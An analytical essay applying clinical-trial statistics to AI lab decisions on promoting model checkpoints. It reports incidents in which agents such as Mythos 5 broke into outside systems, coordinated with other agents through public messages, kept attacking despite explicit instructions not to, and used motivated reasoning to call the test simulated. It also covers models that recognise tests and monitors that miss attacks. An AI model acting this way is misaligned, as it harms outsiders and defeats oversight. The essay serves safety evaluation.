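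Labs still have a good reason to treat capability as a dose, because the worst damage a model could do tends to rise with its capability. Capability thresholds, including Google DeepMind's, are based on this reasoning. The third version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels for risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, DeepMind reviews a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before public release. For the levels that concern automated AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

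In the first version of its policy, from May 2024, DeepMind aimed to repeat tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute, compared with fourfold for Anthropic. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold rise takes almost ten months. Like the other two labs' policies, DeepMind's gave no error rates. A lab can use a threshold to identify when failures would become more serious, but it still has to measure how often they happen.

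### Harm that nobody notices

An AI agent that breaks into a computer does the harm at once, but people may take months to find out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

A fourth case took even longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, staff found a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 in those tests. If a lab promotes a new checkpoint every two months and takes seven months to discover a fault, it will have promoted three or four successors by then.

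Time-weighted designs such as TITE-CRM can't repair this, because they assume that doctors will learn each patient's outcome in the end. When nobody notices a harmful act, the lab records a success. If its monitoring catches only a share s of harmful acts, the upper bound after n apparently clean tasks is not 3/n but

3/(s × n)

With 300,000 clean tasks and monitoring that catches half of all harm, the bound is 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

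Monitors may catch only a small share of the cases that matter most. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack sound legitimate.

Labs have an advantage over doctors because they can search records of a model's past behavior, while doctors can't go back and test a former patient's blood from months ago. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A lab can therefore recheck a promotion decision whenever it learns of a new kind of harm. But this search covered only one kind of harm and came long after the promotion decisions that depended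 on it.

Canary releases still work for crashes and other faults that show up in error counts. For sentinel dosing and fixed review periods, a lab needs to base the wait on how long it takes to detect harm. It could measure this by planting known faults and recording how long its staff take to find them.

### Shared flaws and hostile users

Copies of a model are in one way better test subjects than patients, because every copy of a checkpoint has the same weights, while some patients are frailer than others. If a lab draws tasks at random from its real traffic, the failure rate it measures includes the effects of any shared flaw, and the rule of three works as intended. This is a strong argument for relying on the rule in ordinary use, as long as next month's tasks resemble this month's.

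It doesn't cover tests that repeat the same scenario. UK AISI ran Opus 5.5 three times on each of its 100 scenarios. No attacks in 300 independent runs would put the true rate for such scenarios below 1%. If the three runs of a scenario always ended the same way, however, there would be only 100 separate cases, and the bound would be 3%. Between these extremes, the effective number of cases is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

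where n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as 150 and the bound is 2%.

Agents can also influence one another. TechSpot reports that during the July test Mythos 5 left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents taking the test, with instructions for reusing the accounts and tools it had created. Later agents found the messages and followed them. eWeek reports that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, which leaves one among the other 79. The overall rate was therefore 8%, but it was 21% for Mythos 5 and 1% for the rest. The 21% may be partly due to earlier runs influencing later ones.

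A shared flaw can also stay hidden until many copies fail together, as Windows computers did when CrowdStrike's update first used the 21st field. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that some event, such as many agents reading the same misleading web page, makes 100,000 copies commit one harmful act each. The average is 1,000 harmful acts a month, but the lab has an 89% chance of seeing none in a given year.

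Attackers are the hardest case because they search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, whereas no patient looks for the circumstances in which a drug is most toxic. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that works across many forbidden requests, so once somebody has one, the model's average refusal rate is no longer a useful limit on what that person can obtain.

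For ordinary use, a lab can fix its rules by randomly assigning each user to the candidate or the incumbent, and by counting scenarios instead of runs. Rules based on average rates fail against attackers. The European rule of stopping after one serious reaction fits attacks better, because a single working universal jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail. But if skilled testers can eventually break every model, a lab with this rule will never promote anything unless it decides beforehand how many hours of expert effort a candidate must withstand.

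### What a rollback leaves behind

Canary releases rely on rollback more than drug trials do. A doctor can stop treatment but can't take back a dose, so medical researchers limit harm in advance by using small groups and low starting doses. Those precautions still work when a step can't be reversed.

Google's error budget needs to be adjusted because harm can outlast a rollback, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose one session in 1,000 leaks a confidential file, and the candidate runs 2,000 sessions before engineers roll it back. On average, two files will have leaked by then. A faster rollback would reduce the number of leaks but couldn't undo any that had already happened.

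Stopping an agent partway through a task has the same limit. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident from a point after Mythos 5 had begun to act against the developer. Models that did not continue the attack typically left the earlier actions in place. A lab that replaces a faulty agent must also look for the accounts it opened, the messages it sent and the files it changed.

Stolen weights are worse because the lab loses control of the model altogether. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) contrast AI models with drugs that fail in trials, which sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use them. Thieves can copy a checkpoint that its developer never released, yet every rule in the table treats holding as the safe choice. Deleting the checkpoint removes this risk, but then the lab can't study it to learn what went wrong.

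However, much of an AI model's work is easy to undo. Programmers can reverse code changes, and nobody has to send a letter that a model drafted. People can also block a harmful action before it takes effect. In the July incident, a person rejected the malicious code, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek. A lab can keep this protection by requiring human approval for payments, outside messages and deletions, although this will slow its agents.

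### Models that recognise a test

Patients in a dose-escalation trial know that they are in one, which may change how they describe their pain but not their platelet count. A lab testing a checkpoint wants to measure the model's behaviour, which may change if the model detects that it is being tested.

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognized its simulated audits as tests, partly with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. It first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. In the rest, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of recognition, usually without any mention in its text, and another 9.4% were unclear. Of the conversations, 71.3% showed no unspoken recognition, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives the remainder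 as about 29%. In a sample of real coding work by staff, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed signs of recognition.

The gap doesn't prove that recognition made the model behave better. To test this, Anthropic dampened the internal signals associated with recognition in an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly as help with misuse, but stayed below the level of Opus 4.6 without dampening. This is the best evidence that Mythos Preview's good results were mostly genuine, but it isn't conclusive because Anthropic could only weaken the signals so far before the model's output began to degrade.

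Recognizing a test can distort a model's results in either direction. The model may behave unusually well if it suspects its alignment is being tested, or attack targets it would otherwise leave alone if it thinks it is in a harmless simulation. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the developer as a simulated persona.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much that description mattered. They took the summary of the task so far, from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test. The model then continued from there, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it attacked in all 25 replays. When they also added a section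 headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question, and when the models were asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch was clear in three of them. Even so, a lab that relied on asking Mythos 5 about its limits would have been badly misled about what the model did during a long task.

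The model often gave poor reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. It cited instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's files, though many human programmers keep such instructions. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

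The later improvement is hard to interpret because models may recognize the test. Across the 100 scenarios, the possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It came up much more often with the newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, so UK AISI couldn't tell whether they were safer or better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

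Suppose Opus 5.5 recognised the test in 90% of its 300 runs and behaved well in those runs because it did. Only the other 30 runs would then be evidence about real use. Even if those 30 were independent, the upper bound on the model's attack rate would rise from 1% to about 10%. Running the same test more often would help very little, because nine out of ten additional runs would not be evidence about real use either.

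Bad test results need less of a discount than clean ones when a model may recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated, since models also mistake real work for a simulation. They cite a rate of 0.76% for this mistake in OpenAI's internal traffic. Test recognition therefore weakens stopping rules much less than it weakens rules that promote a candidate after a clean test. A stopping rule can still hold a candidate back wrongly if the model attacks only because it has correctly identified a simulation.

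Developers can repair promotion rules by making tests harder to distinguish from real work. UK AISI has built a test environment that imitates a coding agent inside an AI company, and OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations has the same purpose. A canary release goes further because it uses real tasks, but it also exposes real people to the candidate checkpoint.

### Could a regulator approve models like drugs?

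So far the labs have judged their own candidates. Some researchers and politicians want a government agency to judge them instead, as the FDA does for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before it takes a further step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The regulator's power to refuse makes the testing more rigorous, because a company that will need approval for its next product has reason to satisfy the regulator now.

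They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that may not hold for advanced AI. The FDA can identify the product, since a molecule stays the same from trial to pharmacy. It knows which companies are developing drugs and which trials they are running. Doctors know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them.

Customers can change an AI model's risks after approval by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. Developers keep much of their testing private. Most seriously, nobody has a full list of the harms to test for. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests by hired attackers with banks' stress tests before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They think the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of well-defined risks that can be measured in large samples.

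Each point has a reasonable reply. A regulator could approve a checkpoint together with its safeguards and tools, and require a new application when any of them changes beyond agreed limits. The FDA already does something similar with change plans for medical software. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that the largest training runs need so much computing power that data centres could report them. Measurement has also improved since they wrote, and UK AISI can now compare eight models on the same kind of attack. But UK AISI built that comparison after an incident revealed the behaviour, so Carpenter and Ezell's objection about unforeseen harms still stands.

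Carpenter and Ezell argue that a government doesn't have to choose between licensing and the lawsuits and legal duties that critics of licensing prefer, because drug approval exists alongside both. They also don't claim that approving AI models is impossible. The US drug law of 1906 gave the government power to inspect and remove products but no general veto over new drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as statistics and clinical trials developed. They acknowledge that with this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

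The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release can no longer be the main means of control, and that more weight should go to staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This approach fits the evidence on test recognition and late detection better than a single approval decision before launch. But in medicine, follow-up after approval has fallen short. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies.

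Repeated authorisation would also require a regulator with the power to demand access to the model. UK AISI has no power to block a release, and eWeek reports that Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of the institute's pre-release testing.

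## A worked promotion rule and its error rates

Anyone can calculate a promotion rule's error rates if its author states which harm rates are acceptable and how much evidence each decision needs. The rule in this section uses invented numbers for illustration, and a lab would have to choose its own. The first calculations assume that tasks are independent and that staff notice every harm immediately, and later ones drop those assumptions.

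Suppose a lab wants to use a candidate as an agent for customers. It counts severe events, such as deleting a customer's data or publishing a secret. A good candidate causes one severe event per million tasks, which the lab accepts, and a bad one causes one per 100,000, which is too many. The lab gives each candidate 1,000 tasks, then 10,000, then 100,000, then 1,000,000, and finally the incumbent's whole workload.

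### Stopping at the first event

The simplest rule is to stop at any severe event. A candidate that causes severe events at rate p per task has probability e^(−np) of completing n tasks without one. The first three stages add up to 111,000 tasks, so a lab that promoted candidates at that point would promote 89% of good ones (e^−0.111) and 33% of bad ones (e^−1.11).

The fourth stage brings the total to 1,111,000 tasks. By the end of it, the rule has stopped nearly every bad candidate, but also 67% of the good ones. Over that many tasks, a good candidate causes about one severe event on average and a bad one about 11. A single event is therefore a sign that the candidate is good, but the rule stops the candidate anyway.

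### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published a test that takes account of how many tasks a candidate has completed as well as how many events it has caused. After each task, the lab asks how much more likely the record so far would be if the candidate were bad than if it were good. For k events in n tasks, that ratio is

10ᵏ × e^(−0.000009n)

Each event multiplies the ratio by ten, because the bad rate is ten times the good one. About 256,000 tasks without an event divide it by ten. The lab stops if the ratio gets high enough, promotes if it gets low enough, and otherwise continues.

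The two boundaries depend on the errors the lab will accept, here 5% false holds and 10% false promotions. The lab wants to stop 90% of bad candidates and only 5% of good ones, so it stops when the record is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times as likely for a bad candidate. It promotes when the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105. In logarithms:

stop when 2.303k − 0.000009n ≥ 2.890

promote when 2.303k − 0.000009n ≤ −2.251

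With no events, the lab promotes the candidate after 2.251 ÷ 0.000009, or about 250,000 tasks. One event can't stop the candidate, since 2.303 is less than 2.890, but it raises the requirement to 506,000 tasks. Two events stop the candidate if both occur in the first 190,000 or so tasks.

| Severe events so far | Promote when total tasks reach | Stop if the latest event came within the first |
|---|---|---|
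| 0 | 250,000 | – |
| 1 | 506,000 | never |
| 2 | 762,000 | 190,000 tasks |
| 3 | 1,018,000 | 446,000 tasks |

Wald's boundaries are approximate because an event usually pushes the ratio well past the stopping boundary. Summing the probabilities of every possible sequence of events gives a false hold rate of 2.3% and a false promotion rate of 10.3%. The next table compares the chance of promotion under the three rules.

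| True rate of severe events | No events in three stages | No events in four stages | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (good) | 89% | 33% | 98% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 57% | 0.4% | 46% |
| 1 in 100,000 (bad) | 33% | practically nil | 10% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 11% | practically nil | 0.7% |

Like Netflix's confidence sequences, the test allows a check after every task. It takes 316,000 tasks on average for a good candidate and 226,000 for a bad one. A fixed-length test with about the same false promotion rate would need 389,000 tasks, allow one event, and hold back 6% of good candidates.

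However, this rule increases exposure to bad candidates. Because one event no longer stops the trial, 70% of them reach the fourth stage, compared with 33% under the simplest rule, and each bad candidate causes an average of 2.3 severe events before the lab decides. A 10% false promotion rate is also high for a lab that tests many candidates. Under an error budget like that of Feng and colleagues, with 0.2 expected bad approvals in 15 months, the lab could test only about two bad candidates in that time.

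### Harm that staff learn about late

Suppose the candidate handles 10,000 tasks an hour. A bad candidate then causes a severe event every ten hours on average. If a report takes 30 minutes to reach someone who can stop the candidate, the candidate causes an average of 0.05 more events in the meantime. If the report takes two weeks, the candidate causes about 34 more.

A long reporting delay also ruins the test. At that speed the candidate completes 250,000 tasks in 25 hours. If every report takes two weeks, the lab will have heard of no events when the tasks finish, so it will promote every candidate. It should therefore count a task as clean only after two weeks have passed without a report. If the lab waits two weeks after each of the first three stages, and again after the first 139,000 tasks of the fourth, promotion takes about eight weeks instead of a day. A bad candidate then causes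 1.4 severe events on average during the last batch, compared with ten if the lab runs the whole stage before waiting.

Vaccine monitors have a similar problem with cases that doctors report late or withdraw. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that monitors can add a real case to the count when they find it without causing more false alarms, but must adjust the boundary for cases that turn out not to be real. These rules are enough for a system that only decides whether to raise an alarm. But a lab may already have promoted the candidate when a late event comes in, so it has to keep counting after promotion and keep the old incumbent ready to return.

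### Comparing the candidate with past incumbents

Wald's test sets fixed limits only on severe events, so it doesn't protect against bio-creep in anything else. The lab can add a test of more common failures, such as tasks the agent gets wrong, and compare the candidate with every past incumbent. The lab still has the incumbents' weights, so it can run them in a sandbox on copies of the same tasks.

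Suppose each past incumbent fails 1% of tasks and the lab's non-inferiority margin is 0.2 percentage points. With 68,000 tasks per version, which the third stage can supply, a candidate that is 0.2 points worse than an incumbent has a 5% chance of passing that comparison, and an equally good candidate has a 2% chance of failing it. With five past incumbents, the comparisons would hold back at most 10% of candidates that are as good as all of them.

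For severe events, a comparison with the incumbent is much weaker. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* describes how one trial monitored intussusception, a rare bowel blockage. If a harmless vaccine and a placebo go to groups of equal size, each new case is equally likely to come from either group, so the researchers could work out how many vaccine cases would be too many to be explained by chance. If a candidate and an incumbent each do half the tasks, the first five events would all have to come from the candidate for the one-sided p-value to fall below 5%, and it would then be 1 in 32, or about 3%. A bad candidate needs 500,000 tasks on average to produce five events, and Wald's test would usually have stopped it by then.

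Even so, comparing the two versions prevents a mistake that fixed limits can't. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink chose Wald's kind of test and tried it on whooping cough vaccines. An older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, although earlier studies had found the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had changed greatly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. Similarly, a lab that improves its monitoring between versions could conclude that the new checkpoint is worse when the lab is only detecting more problems. Running both versions at the same time, under the same monitoring, removes this error.

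### Single events that stop everything

For some harms, the lab should stop all use of the candidate after a single suspected case until investigators have ruled it out, as in the European rules for trials in healthy volunteers. These harms might include the model copying its own weights, switching off monitoring or breaking into an outsider's computer.

The list of events that trigger a stop has to be short, because stops also hold back good candidates. If good candidates trigger a stop once in ten million tasks on average, counting false alarms that staff can't clear, the rule holds back another 2.5% of them before they reach 250,000 tasks. If they trigger one in every million tasks, it holds back another 22%. The rule also misses some dangerous models. A candidate that breaks into an outsider's computer once in 100,000 tasks on average has an 8% chance of completing 250,000 tasks without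 doing so.

### Who may override the rule

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the candidate without first proving that something is wrong. Only people outside the team that trained it should be able to restart it, and they should give their reasons in writing. Nobody should be able to promote a candidate that has crossed a stopping boundary. If engineers change it, it becomes a new candidate and its count of completed tasks restarts at zero.

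These restrictions are strict because if managers overrule even a quarter of stops, the false promotion rate rises from 10% to 33%, as high as under the simplest rule with three stages.

Managers can get the same result less openly by deciding that an event wasn't severe. The lab should define severe events before the trial and have people who don't know how close the count is to a boundary classify them. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* similarly recommends that sponsors set safety criteria in advance, even for trials without a comparison group. If the definition proves wrong, the lab can change it for the next candidate.

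### When the assumptions fail

The stated error rates can be far too low when an assumption fails. The table shows the error rates of the Wald boundaries when the lab uses them without noticing the failure. The true average rates of harm are the same in every row.

| Situation | Good candidates held back | Bad candidates promoted |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 2.3% | 10% |
| Monitoring catches half of severe events | 0.5% | 46% |
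| Monitoring catches one in five | 0.1% | 90% |
| Events come in groups of ten | 2.5% | 78% |
| Harm occurs only in a kind of task missing from the trial | 0% | 100% |

When monitors catch only half of a bad candidate's events, its event rate appears to be half the true rate. If the lab knows that its monitors catch half, it can halve both rates in the formula, which raises the number of clean tasks it needs from 250,000 to 500,000. A lab that only assumes its monitoring is good cannot tell which row of the table applies.

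Shared flaws can cause severe events in groups, as when ten copies of an agent read the same misleading web page. If a bad candidate causes one group of ten severe events per million tasks on average, it has a 78% chance of completing 250,000 tasks before the first group appears. Counting each group as one event would make the bad candidate even harder to detect, because its measured event rate would be the same as a good candidate's.

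The formula also assumes that a checkpoint's harm rate stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one ChatGPT deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt. Whatever its cause, the variation makes a week without observed harm weaker evidence about the following month than the formula implies. The lab should therefore spread the 250,000 tasks over different days and kinds of user instead of running them in 25 hours.

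### Forecasting rare failures

Live trials detect a bad candidate by the harm it does. Since 2025, researchers have been trying to estimate rare failure rates before release, using far fewer runs than plain sampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that plain sampling takes too many runs to be practical for very reliable models.

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, p, for each prompt in a small test set. They found that the highest p, transformed as −ln(−ln p), rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

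Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, two more tenfold increases bring the exponent to −1.78. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 should then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the test set came close to that rate.

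Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A promotion rule instead depends on how often harm will happen across all tasks. The closest quantity they forecast was the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment. With 1,000 test prompts, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, which is larger than the factor of ten between the good and bad candidates in the example.

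The forecast also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as real ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the forecast to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply to real user prompts marked as toxic with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. They show that this happens when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set, because common prompts may contain no information about it. They propose training models to make the forecast accurate. This training reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

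### Making failures common enough to count

Other researchers estimate a model's failure rate by studying a less safe version that fails often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) change a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each one, the original's rate is 0.20 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs.

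Angell and colleagues also found that rewording one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate that is accurate for one prompt may therefore be far off for a similar one.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse. They measure the failure rate in blends that still fail often, then extend the trend to the original model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one such measurement. They start with a safety-trained model and reverse the effect of that training in steps, continuing past the earlier model if necessary. In one example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at 5.5 steps from the safe version. If the rate fell fivefold with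 each step, the safe version would fail in about one of every 58,000 outputs. They estimate how fast the rate actually falls from the probabilities the model gave to each word of the failed outputs.

Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Each estimate needed about 1,000 labelled outputs, whereas direct counting can need hundreds of thousands. This is the most precise of these results, but it comes from one small model writing short pieces of code in answer to fixed prompts. Even a threefold error matters here, because if the estimate is three in a million, the true rate could be anywhere from one to nine in a million.

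A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post raises the more basic objection that the unsafe version may fail in different ways from the real model. If it insults users with one word and the real model uses another, the trend for the first word gives a false estimate of insults overall. Reichherzer and colleagues found this problem in some of their coding tasks. When the unsafe version rarely produced the real model's kind of failure, reweighting its answers gave estimates up to 77 times too low. Extending the trend usually worked much better, though one such estimate was eight times too low.

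### How far forecasts can replace live trials

OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations comes closest to a live trial because it uses real requests and measures a rate across all of them. A lab could run the whole Wald test this way and require 250,000 clean simulated tasks before a customer sees the candidate. For agents, the lab would also have to simulate files and websites. Williams and colleagues built a simulator and asked another model to pick the real session out of a pair. The model chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

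Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If a bad candidate's rate looks five times too low in simulation, it passes the Wald test 90% of the time (the 1 in 500,000 rate in the table of promotion chances). Simulation also misses faults too rare to appear in its sample.

Forecasts are therefore useful for rejecting candidates, but not yet reliable enough to promote them without a live trial. Suppose 30 of a lab's next 100 candidates are bad, and a forecast catches half of the bad ones without rejecting any good ones. If the lab uses only live trials, it promotes about three bad candidates, and the 30 bad candidates cause about 68 severe events during their trials. If it uses the forecast to reject candidates before the trials, it promotes one or two bad ones, and the remaining bad candidates cause about 34 severe events. If it relied on the forecast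 alone, it would promote 15 bad candidates.
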